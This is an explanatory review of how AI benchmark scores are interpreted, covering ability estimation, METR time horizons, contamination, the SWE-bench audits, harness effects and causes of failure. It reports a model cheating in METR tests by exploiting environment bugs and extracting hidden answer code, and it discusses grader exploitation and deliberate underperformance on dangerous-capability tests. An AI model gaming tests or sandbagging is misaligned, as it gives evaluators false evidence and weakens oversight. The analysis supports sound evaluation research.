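To estimate an ability, Zhou and colleagues use only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand for that ability. They plot a model's success rate at each level of that demand, fit a falling S-shaped curve and find the level where the curve crosses 50 percent. For Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, the estimate for natural science was 4.3. Its accuracy on the same questions was 62 percent, but accuracy depends on the mix of questions. If an evaluator repeated the level-5 questions 500 times, accuracy would fall below 40 percent while the ability estimate would stay at 4.3.

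The strongest models in the study were still right more than half the time on some level-5 questions, so their curves had not fallen to 50 percent at the highest level tested. Zhou and colleagues fix the far end of every curve by adding an artificial point, zero success at level 20, and giving it half the total weight in the fit. An ability estimate above 5 therefore depends partly on where they put that point.

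The 18 abilities form a profile. Among the study's 15 language models, knowledge depended mainly on size, while models trained to reason at length before answering did better at logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information. They also did better at modelling other minds, though only around 300 questions tested this.

Comparing a model's ability profile with a new question's demands gives a prediction and a reason for it. If the question requires level 4 in some ability and the model has only level 2, the model will probably fail because its level in that ability is too low.

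For their main predictive test, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each language model instead of using the profiles. The program predicted success on individual questions from their demand levels and a measure of how hard each question is to guess. They scored the predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen success had received a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. Random predictions would score 0.5, as would giving every question the model's average accuracy.

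On new questions from familiar tasks, the program scored 0.84, level with a language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions. On held-out tasks, the program scored 0.81 and the fine-tuned model 0.79. On held-out benchmarks, the program fell to 0.75 and the fine-tuned model fell much further.

This is good evidence that the ratings capture an aspect of difficulty that carries over to unfamiliar tasks. The drop to 0.75 also gives a rough idea of how much is lost when the tasks change. But the program learned directly from the demand levels, so its success is less direct evidence for the ability profiles.

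### Bringing in model size

Another approach infers abilities from the correlations between benchmark scores instead of using ratings. If the same models do well on several tests, one ability may explain their success on all of them. *Factor analysis*, which psychologists have long used on human test scores, models each score as a combination of a few hidden factors plus an error specific to that test. In large collections of language models, it tends to find one dominant factor that correlates strongly with model size.

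Computer scientists have their own method, the *observational scaling law*, which compresses benchmark scores into a few components and uses these to predict performance on other tasks. The compression doesn't separate out errors specific to one benchmark, such as those caused by an awkward answer format, so those errors become part of the estimated capabilities.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) combines the two in a *structured capabilities model*. A language model's size influences its hidden capabilities, and these influence its scores, with a separate error for each benchmark. Kearns transformed the scores so that each would follow an S-shaped curve as capability increased, then fitted the structured model to the results of 4,395 open models on 19 sets of reasoning questions.

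The structured model did better than a factor model on the same transformed data by two standard measures that reward fit and penalise extra parameters, but slightly worse by measures of fit alone. In an ordinary factor model, the largest factor accounted for 72 percent of the variation that the tests had in common, compared with 41 percent in the structured model. Kearns attributes the removal of this dominant factor to the structured model, but the transformation seems to be responsible, because the factor model on transformed data also had a largest factor of 41 percent without using size. The three main factors in the structured model still correlated with size.

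Kearns then held back each of the 19 sets in turn and predicted the scores of the best-performing models on it. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for the observational scaling law, and 3.561 for a prediction from size alone. The difference between the structured model and the scaling law was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70 percent of it came from a single set of questions about sequences of events. These results are strong evidence for estimating capabilities rather than just counting parameters, but weak evidence for preferring the structured model to the scaling law.

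### The length of tasks a system can complete

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, summarises a system's ability at software and research tasks in a single number, the *time horizon*. A system's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the system completes about half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure with a set of 170 tasks.

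In a note from March, METR (2026) gives the formula for the probability that a system succeeds:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the system's 50 percent horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. If β is 1, the system succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and 20 percent of the time on tasks four times as long. This model is close to item response theory, except that METR takes an item's difficulty from human working time instead of other systems' answers, so a system's horizon does not depend on which other systems are in the study.

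There is little data at the long end of the scale. In January, METR (2026) released an expanded set of 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. By February, METR (2026) was calling the expanded set "nearly saturated". METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record of its results, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

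The new set of tasks produced different estimates. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. Most of the new values were within the old margins of error. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which would mean that the two sets measure slightly different quantities.

The March note examines other choices, mostly using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which then had a horizon of about 12 hours. That model occasionally failed tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When METR replaced its results on those short tasks with perfect ones, the 50 percent horizon fell to 9 hours. The estimate fell because the curve has only one slope. A few failures on easy tasks make the whole curve shallower, so it reaches 50 percent at a longer task length.

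The human times are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80 percent of single timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest listed times are likely to be overestimates, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest systems. A rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30 percent, though METR cannot rule out anything from 0 to 60 percent. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the horizon dropped because a handful of them have a large effect on it.

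In June, METR (2026) found that its estimated horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, depended on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The model cheated often, either by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods that the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

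| How METR scored cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not reported |

Each rule fits a different idea of capability. Counting cheating as success measures what the model can get marked as correct by any means. Counting it as failure treats the model as unable to solve those tasks honestly, although it may never have tried. Leaving the attempts out is close to Harding and Sharadin's proposal to discard outputs not directed at the task, but here it removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

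METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared, it judged that the model was not far beyond other leading systems at software and research. OpenAI reviewed and approved the post before publication, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

### What a good fit leaves open

If estimated abilities predict results that the analyst held back, then the chosen abilities and demands contain information about success. Such predictions are useful even if the list is partly wrong, since a customer who wants to know whether a model will handle a certain kind of request may not care why. But the analyst chose the list before fitting anything, and different lists can predict about equally well. Zhou and colleagues found that six of their scales predicted success about as well as the full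 set. Kearns ran his analysis four ways, with and without model size and with and without the transformation, and all four fit acceptably by the usual thresholds.

The choice of which skills to list can also change the estimate of a particular ability. Jo and Wilson analysed the same answers with a cognitive diagnostic model and with a *Bayesian network*, in which some skills depend on others. Several language models had done badly at recommending films. The diagnostic model could account for this only by lowering their scores for social reasoning. The network also included world knowledge, so it could attribute much of the failure to that, and it gave markedly higher scores for social reasoning. Nobody could tell from the answers alone which analysis was right. Jo and Wilson recommend repeating an analysis under other plausible theories, which will reveal such disagreements, but only among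 theories somebody has thought of.

Leaving a relevant feature out of the layout can lead to wrong conclusions about an agent's abilities, as it did for one of Burden and colleagues' artificial agents. The agent had object permanence in tasks where the reward was under a cup, but it passed only 10 percent of the other tasks. The layout did not record the type of task, and the cup tasks happened to be the only object-permanence tasks without platforms, so the analysis indicated that the agent lacked object permanence and also had trouble with platforms. More trials of the same tasks would have made that conclusion look firmer. Cup tasks with platforms could have shown that platforms were not the problem, but the team had no reason to ask for them until somebody suspected that the type of task mattered.

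## Explanations of success other than the ability tested

A high score has five common explanations other than the ability the test is meant to measure. Each predicts at least one result that the ability does not, so an evaluator can check it by changing one feature of the test and keeping the rest the same.

| Explanation | Source of the right answers | What it predicts | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
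| Contamination | Training data that contained the items or close copies | Lower scores on unseen items of equal difficulty | New or rewritten items |
| Shortcut | A clue that happens to accompany the right answer | Success when only the clue is left, failure when it points the wrong way | Items with the clue isolated or reversed |
| Training aimed at the test | Practice with one kind of question and answer format | A gain that disappears in other formats | The same content in a new format |
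| Exploitation of the grader | Output that passes the check without completing the task | Passes that a stricter grader rejects | A second, independent grader |
| Help from the harness | Tools, retries or information from the surrounding software | Different scores for one model in different harnesses | The same model with parts of the harness removed |

### Test items in the training data

*Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can happen by accident. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a tool that searches huge collections of web text for exact matches, found contaminated items from several sources. Many benchmarks take their items from the web, online quizzes copy items from benchmarks, and blogs and papers quote items as examples. Most of the contaminated items appeared with their answers.

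Outsiders can seldom search a commercial model's training data, so they look for signs of contamination in its output. One method, from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), gives a model part of a problem, such as the first 60 percent, and checks whether it can complete the text or even produce the right answer. Success is a sign of contamination because a general method for solving problems would not help with a question that is missing its ending. But a model may have been trained on an item and still be unable to recite it. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) reports recall tests on Adult and Titanic, two datasets so common that models have very probably been trained on them. The models could reconstruct almost nothing, although a different kind of test did find contamination.

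*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes asking a model for a solution in several separate sessions, on the idea that a memorised solution will be the same each time, while solutions the model works out will vary. But a model could also give the same solution each time because the problem has only one obvious solution. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a set of coding tasks, compares models' passing solutions with the original human ones. The two were too different for word-for-word recall to explain the passes, but a model could still have benefited from remembering roughly what the original change did.

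### The SWE-bench Verified audit

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real Python projects. The model receives a description of an issue and the code from before the fix. After the model changes the code, hidden tests check that the issue is gone and that everything else still works. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and removed those that seemed unfair. It became a standard measure of coding ability. After the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, OpenAI investigated whether the models or the problems caused the remaining failures.

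OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of at least 59.4 percent of the problems. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One problem's tests, for example, import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One problem came from a change that fixed three issues, but its description covered only one of them. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

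These results mean that at least 82 of the 500 problems are faulty. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score about 84 percent. The results do not mean that most of the benchmark is faulty, because the 138 problems were not a random sample.

The same investigation found contamination. OpenAI first noticed it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, the web framework involved, might have added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem for up to 15 turns, and found strong signs of contamination in all three.

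The published examples vary in strength. Given only the ID of one problem, Gemini produced the description and the fix, which is hard to explain without exposure to that problem. Claude quoted a comment and some code word for word, but the fix had deleted those lines. They were in the public project before the fix, so remembering them does not show that Claude had seen the fix.

OpenAI gave examples but no count. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, had experts reveal each problem to a model piece by piece and check its replies for details they had not yet revealed. For every model, they found clear evidence of leakage on more than 65 percent of the problems. On more than 18 percent, the model recalled part of the actual fix or its tests. The larger figure includes cases where a model only named the right file or function, which someone who knows the project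 well could sometimes guess.

Faulty tests lower a score by rejecting correct solutions, while contamination, or earlier exposure to the solutions, raises it. A model that has memorized the original fix can also reproduce the names and extra features that an unfair test requires, and so pass where a better programmer would fail. The 31 nearly impossible problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the six-month gain that prompted the audit. A score of 80 percent could therefore overestimate or underestimate success on fair, unseen problems.

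OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30 percent of those tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. If about 30 percent of the tasks were broken, a model that passed 80 percent must have passed some broken ones. According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic instead screened several versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorisation and left out the suspect problems when it reported results for Claude Opus 4.7, which helps only to the extent that the screening catches memorised problems.

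### Scores on altered items

If a model has memorised the answers to a benchmark, changing the questions so that the answers change should lower its score. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Mirzadeh and colleagues built the benchmark *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) by changing the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K problems to make 50 new versions of each. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the new versions. In another experiment, they added an irrelevant statement to each problem, such as a remark that some of the fruit was small, and accuracy fell by up to 65 percent. They concluded that language models were matching patterns and not really reasoning.

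Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the name-and-number experiment on 20 of the models, with an analysis that accounted for the 50 versions of each question being related. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. With just 100 original questions, the analysis could have missed small drops in the others. But the new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after adjusting for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant.

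The causes seemed to differ between models. One small model, phi-2, showed no significant drop when it wrote a program and a computer did the arithmetic. Two others did worse on the new versions only when the prompt used the original format. Długosz and colleagues could explain this only by patterns learned in training. All 20 models are small and old by current standards.

Newer models still lose accuracy when evaluators alter the items, but the size of the loss depends on the alteration. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) transformed the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, in 13 ways. GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8 percent, while open models lost far more. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 percent, mostly because it refused to process the strange-looking prompts. GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy from typing errors. In *Lexical Perturbations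 Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated typing errors reduced its accuracy from 88 to 77 percent on a set of yes-or-no questions and from 95 to 79 percent on questions about everyday physical tasks. The average loss rose to 14.7 points when the model used its extended reasoning mode.

The scrambled and misspelt problems in these two experiments keep their original answers, unlike the problems in *GSM-Symbolic*. A model that had memorised the AIME answers could decode the text, recognise the problem and give the right number. The small losses of GPT-5.4 and Gemini show that these models can cope with odd text, but are little evidence against contamination.

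### Difficulty added by the alteration

A model that has the ability being tested may still score lower on altered items, because the alteration may add difficulty of its own. In *GSM-Symbolic*, larger numbers added such difficulty. In the AIME study, Gemini scored 99 percent on problems from 2024 in a layout called Snake when the text ran horizontally, but 65 percent when it ran vertically. The mathematics was identical, so the lower score must come from difficulty reading the text.

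Evaluators can control for particular kinds of difficulty. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) compared original and altered GSM8K problems that needed the same number of calculation steps, and every model still did worse on the altered ones. This rules out extra steps as the reason, but not awkward wording. For the experiment with irrelevant statements, *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) used a control set with neutral filler of the same length, containing the same numbers. If accuracy falls further with the irrelevant statements than with the filler, the extra length and numbers cannot fully explain the drop.

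A more general control is to make the same alteration to items that the model cannot have seen. The score should fall on these items too if the alteration itself makes items harder, but only on the old items if the model was relying on memory.

Chen and colleagues used this control with SWE-bench Verified. They reworded the descriptions, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the parts relevant to the fix, all without changing what the program did. They then did the same to 110 problems created after GPT-5.4-mini was released.

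| Model and problems | Solved, original code | Solved, rewritten code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, SWE-bench Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, the 300 problems with the strongest signs of leakage | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 110 newer problems | 17.3% | 17.3% |

Most of the loss came from the new names. Renaming alone lowered the scores of the three models tested with it by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the descriptions lowered scores by at most 2 points.

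The unchanged score on newer problems suggests that familiarity rather than added difficulty caused the drops, but the evidence is weak. GPT-5.4-mini solved only 19 of the 110 newer problems. If rewriting had reduced its success in the same proportion as on the old problems, the model would have solved 14 or 15, and chance could easily hide a difference that small. Rewriting also made the newer problems somewhat more work, since the model took 8 percent more actions and read 22 percent more tokens.

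As with sensitivity to wording, whether familiarity with a project counts as an error depends on the capability claim. A programmer who works on Django benefits from a model that knows Django's file names, but scores on rewritten code are more informative for a company with private code.

### Shortcuts in the items

A *shortcut* is a way to get the right answer without the ability that the test is meant to measure. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya gives the example of the Winograd Schema Challenge. In one item, a tree has crashed through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired. The model must decide whether "it" means the tree or the roof. A model can answer correctly from word associations, without the common sense the item was supposed to require, because people write about repairing roofs much more often than about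 repairing trees.

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues isolated such clues by turning the sentences into nonsense that no person could be expected to answer correctly. RoBERTa, a language model that had in some cases scored more than 80 percent on the real test, correctly answered at least 60 percent of the nonsense items. Guessing would give 50 percent, so clues explained at least part of its success.

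A model could pass some SWE-bench problems by copying the solution from the problem's description or comments. *Cross-Context Verification* cites a manual review by Aleithan and colleagues in which 32.67 percent of successful fixes were for such problems. New problems from the same kind of source could have the same flaw, so replacing the old ones would not remove it.

Evaluators can also make the clue point to the wrong answer. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) described invented languages to several models in plain English, without examples. The rules went against common patterns in ordinary text, so following those patterns often led to the wrong answer. The models still tended to shift their output in the direction the rules required, and a few translations matched the answer key exactly. These results count against the view that language models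 rely on surface patterns alone, but they cannot show that any particular benchmark score was achieved without shortcuts.

### Training aimed at the test

A developer can train a model on questions like those in a benchmark without using the items themselves. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, compares this to coaching people for IQ tests, which raises their scores but makes the scores less predictive of their performance on other tasks. He cites a study in which training on the practice portions of question-answering and reading benchmarks doubled the performance of various models. Training on some of the benchmarks lowered performance on others, which would be surprising if the training had improved a general ability.

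An evaluator would not detect this kind of training with new items in the same style, because the practice helps with those too. To detect it, the evaluator has to keep the content and change the format. Fodor cites another study in which changing the order of multiple-choice answers shifted accuracy by up to 25 percentage points, although the order is irrelevant to the knowledge being tested.

An unfamiliar format can also hinder a model that has the ability. When Długosz and colleagues changed the style of the worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B left many answers blank. A useful comparison is to ask very easy questions in the new format, since a model that fails those has a problem with the format, not the subject.

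### Graders and harnesses

An automatic grader passes any output that has certain features. Fodor describes a program that gave the same output to every instruction, in a format designed to mislead AI graders. It fooled graders as advanced as GPT-4 about 80 percent of the time, though it could not do any of the tasks. Capable models sometimes exploit the grader without anyone designing them to, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's time-horizon tests.

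A model can also pass a weak grader with incomplete work, without trying to exploit the grader. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI found tests that covered too little of the requested feature. Its AI reviewers considered this the main fault in 4.1 percent of tasks, and its human reviewers considered it the main fault in 9.4 percent.

An evaluator can control for both problems by grading the passing outputs again in a different way. On RE-Bench, a set of machine learning assignments, researchers read the solutions and rejected several that had done well on the automatic measure but broke the instructions. Regrading only the passes can lower the score but not raise it, so after the SWE-bench audits, it makes sense to recheck a sample of failures too.

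The harness can raise a score by giving the model better tools, more time or feedback. RE-Bench let models submit preliminary solutions and see how they scored, so a model could try many slight variations and keep the best. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the research organisation upgraded the harness, test environments and token limits for its version of the benchmark together in February 2026, and that the scores of the models it retested improved significantly. Epoch could have separated the effects of these changes by making them one at a time.

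A pass that depended on good tools can support a claim about the model and harness together, but one that depended on looking up the answer would not support a claim about either the model or the combined system. The later history of a SWE-bench project contains the human fix, so Epoch AI deletes that history and blocks internet access.

### Correct definitions, wrong applications

A test can also mislead when its items are new, fair and correctly graded. Mancoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, note that exams ask only a few questions about each concept. This works for people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of familiar ways, and a good exam question catches those. If language models misunderstand in other ways, they can answer the same questions correctly and still fail where a person would not. The paper calls this *potemkin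 understanding*, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94 percent of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed about 40 percent of the time when they had to write or edit an example of the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme.

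One objection is that people also recite definitions they cannot apply, so a correct definition may be weak evidence of understanding in anyone. Another is that some of the tasks need additional skills. For example, rhyme depends on sound, but a language model works with fragments of written words, so it may understand the rhyme scheme and still choose a bad rhyme. The experiment also used models that are now old. Despite these objections, defining a concept and applying it are separate task families for a language model, so a high score on one should not replace a test of the other.

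### How often benchmark designers check

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A team of 29 experts recorded how each benchmark's target ability was defined, how its items were chosen and how its conclusions were justified.

| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they claimed to measure | 78.2% |
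| Gave evidence that the test measures that ability | 53.4% |
| Used random sampling for at least some items | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Even these figures may be too favorable. Nearly half of the definitions concerned abilities whose meaning is disputed, and the review counted designers' arguments that their tasks were realistic as evidence of validity. When two experts assessed the same papers, they agreed only moderately. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at these conferences.

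Bean and colleagues recommend testing for contamination, keeping some items private, measuring skills such as formatting separately and analysing models' errors. They apply their advice to GSM8K and judge the benchmark a generally valid test of school mathematics problems, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. They are less satisfied with it as a measure of "logical reasoning", because its designers did not explain how solving such problems relates to reasoning in general.

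## Explanations of failure other than a missing ability

A language model can fail a test despite having the ability being tested, just as a student who knows the material can fail an exam out of nerves. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers readily ask whether a high score overstates a model's ability but tend to take a low score at face value. Millière and Rathkopf use the term *auxiliary oversight* for the mistake of treating every failure as proof that the ability is missing. It overlooks *auxiliary factors*, which are influences on performance other than the target ability.

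They see this as a form of anthropocentric bias, holding models to human standards without a good reason. Another form, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is refusing to credit a model with an ability because its method differs from the human one. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses a related habit called *anthropofabulation*. Someone with this habit expects near-perfect accuracy before crediting a model with a command of grammar, but ignores the slips people make.

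The charge of bias is not enough to establish that any particular failure is misleading, so the evaluator has to remove the suspected obstacle and see whether performance improves, as in the research on babies and chimpanzees.

### Extra demands, too little computation and interference

Some tests require a second ability as well as the one they are meant to measure. Millière and Rathkopf call this an *auxiliary task demand*. In one of their examples, Hu and Frank tested whether language models are sensitive to grammar in two ways. They showed a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asked which sentence was better. They also compared the probabilities the model gave to the two sentences. Models often did better on the second test, presumably because a model can follow a rule of grammar without being able to answer questions about it.

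An unfamiliar format is a common demand of this kind. A model with this problem should fail even easy questions in that format, and should do better when the evaluator simplifies the format or adds a few worked examples. Lampinen used worked examples to recheck a study in which people had beaten language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses. The original study gave people instructions, training and feedback, but gave the models none. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

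Researchers can disagree about what counts as an extra demand. Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched people on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse with a shuffled alphabet, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the alphabet. If Webb and colleagues are right, the models' performance should recover when they can use a program to count.

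A model may also fail because it stops computing too early, which Millière and Rathkopf call a *test-time computational bottleneck*. Evaluators can test for this by allowing more computation and changing nothing else. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model by Geiping and colleagues that repeats an internal processing step as many times as the user chooses. The model had to fill in the blank in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and had to get larger jars because the ___ "were too big". It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

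The last item in their classification, *mechanistic interference*, occurs when a model has a working method but another process disrupts it. Nanda and colleagues found this in small models trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The models had already learned a general method, but memorised answers kept lowering their accuracy on new problems until further training removed the memorisation. An evaluator who sees only a model's outputs can't easily remove this obstacle, so testing for it usually means looking inside the model.

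### Weak elicitation

If weak elicitation caused a low score, the same model should do better with better prompts, tools or memory. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an example from cybersecurity. GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5 percent of the buffer overflows (a type of memory bug) in a benchmark. After another team built new software around it, the same model exploited 71 percent on its first attempt and 100 percent with several attempts.

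The choice of harness has affected recent models just as strongly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, scored by comparing the number of actions a system needs with a human baseline. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly on it. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with *compaction*, which summarises a long history. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

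OpenAI had an obvious interest in that result, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, has found an even larger gap with a newer model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores in two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
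|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The headline figures of 62.7 and 99.9 percent come from different effort settings, but the gap is almost as wide when both harnesses are run at maximum effort. An evaluator who used only the Standard harness might have concluded that more than a third of the benchmark was beyond GPT-6 Astra. Extra reasoning raised the score considerably in that harness but made almost no difference in the other, so memory seems to have been the main obstacle.

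ARC Prize still considers the Standard harness the fair way to compare companies' models, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Each score supports a claim about the conditions it was measured under, and comparing scores from different conditions leads to errors. People widely compared Astra's 99.9 percent, which came from a different harness, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent in the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent. The technology news site TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made the same mismatched comparison.

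### Tokenisation and output limits

A language model receives tokens, not letters or digits. A tokeniser might split 7869 into 786 and 9, for example, which makes it harder for the model to keep track of each digit's place. If tokenisation causes a failure, mistakes should depend on where the tokeniser splits the text and become rarer when the evaluator writes each digit or letter separately.

However, an improvement after such a change can have another cause. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash to write numbers as polynomials before multiplying them, so that 7869 became 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9. Flash then multiplied long numbers more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. Raju and Netrapalli think the powers of x labelled the digits and so helped the model attend to the right ones. An evaluator could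 separate this explanation from tokenisation by comparing the model's accuracy on labelled digits with its accuracy on digits that are only spaced apart.

An output limit can cut a model off before it reaches its answer. If this is why a model fails, its unfinished responses should end exactly at the limit, and there should be fewer of them when the limit is higher. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, checked for this in 2,550 responses from three Qwen and two DeepSeek models. The questions came from MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test unrelated to ARC-AGI-3.

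| Models and test | Output limit in tokens | Cut off before a final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH | 2,048 | 49 of 450 |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 2,048 | 5 of 300 |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 8,192 | 0 of 300 |
| Qwen and DeepSeek, ARC-Challenge | 2,048 | 0 of 750 |

The same limit therefore affected one family of models far more than the other, and only one of the two tests. With the higher limit, DeepSeek finished all five responses that had been cut off, and the grading program marked three right and two wrong. Counting an unfinished response as a failure can thus hide a success, but assuming that the model was about to succeed would be equally wrong. Yang and Hou did not run Qwen on MATH with the higher limit, so their results don't show how many of its 49 unfinished responses would have been right.

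### Refusals and faulty items

A refusal doesn't show whether a model could have done the task. If refusals explain a model's failures, those failures should depend on how a request looks or what it is about, and have little to do with its difficulty. For example, in the experiment with scrambled competition problems, Claude Opus 4.6 lost about half its accuracy, mainly because it refused to process the odd-looking text. The simplest check is to count refusals separately from wrong answers. An evaluator can also try harmless tasks that need the same skills, or test a version of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart mention being able to test such a version as one advantage that evaluators may have over outsiders.

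A system might also do badly on purpose if it recognised that it was being tested for a dangerous ability, and its failures could look exactly like those of a system without the ability. Where this is a realistic possibility, a failed test is weaker evidence that the ability is missing. Repeating the test may not help, because the system could deliberately do badly on every version of it.

Sometimes a system fails because the item or its grading is faulty, as with the flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified. Strong systems, weak systems and people should all fail a faulty item. The evaluator can check for this by having an expert or a reliable program solve the item, then running that solution through the grader.

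Grading errors can change which model scores higher. In Yang and Hou's study, the grading program scored DeepSeek 7.9 percentage points below Qwen on MATH at the lower limit. Yang and Hou sent three AI judges 164 MATH responses that the program had not marked correct, including some from the higher limit. The judges unanimously accepted 118 of them, which put DeepSeek 6.9 points ahead at the lower limit. Yang and Hou warn that they rechecked a larger share of DeepSeek's responses than of Qwen's. But 49 of the 53 Qwen responses they left out had been cut off before an answer, so the unequal checking probably explains little of the reversal. All three judges graded 100 control answers correctly, but no human experts confirmed their verdicts on the disputed responses.

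### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

Output limits and faulty items were central to a public argument that began in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested *reasoning models*, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They chose four puzzles they could make larger without changing the rules.

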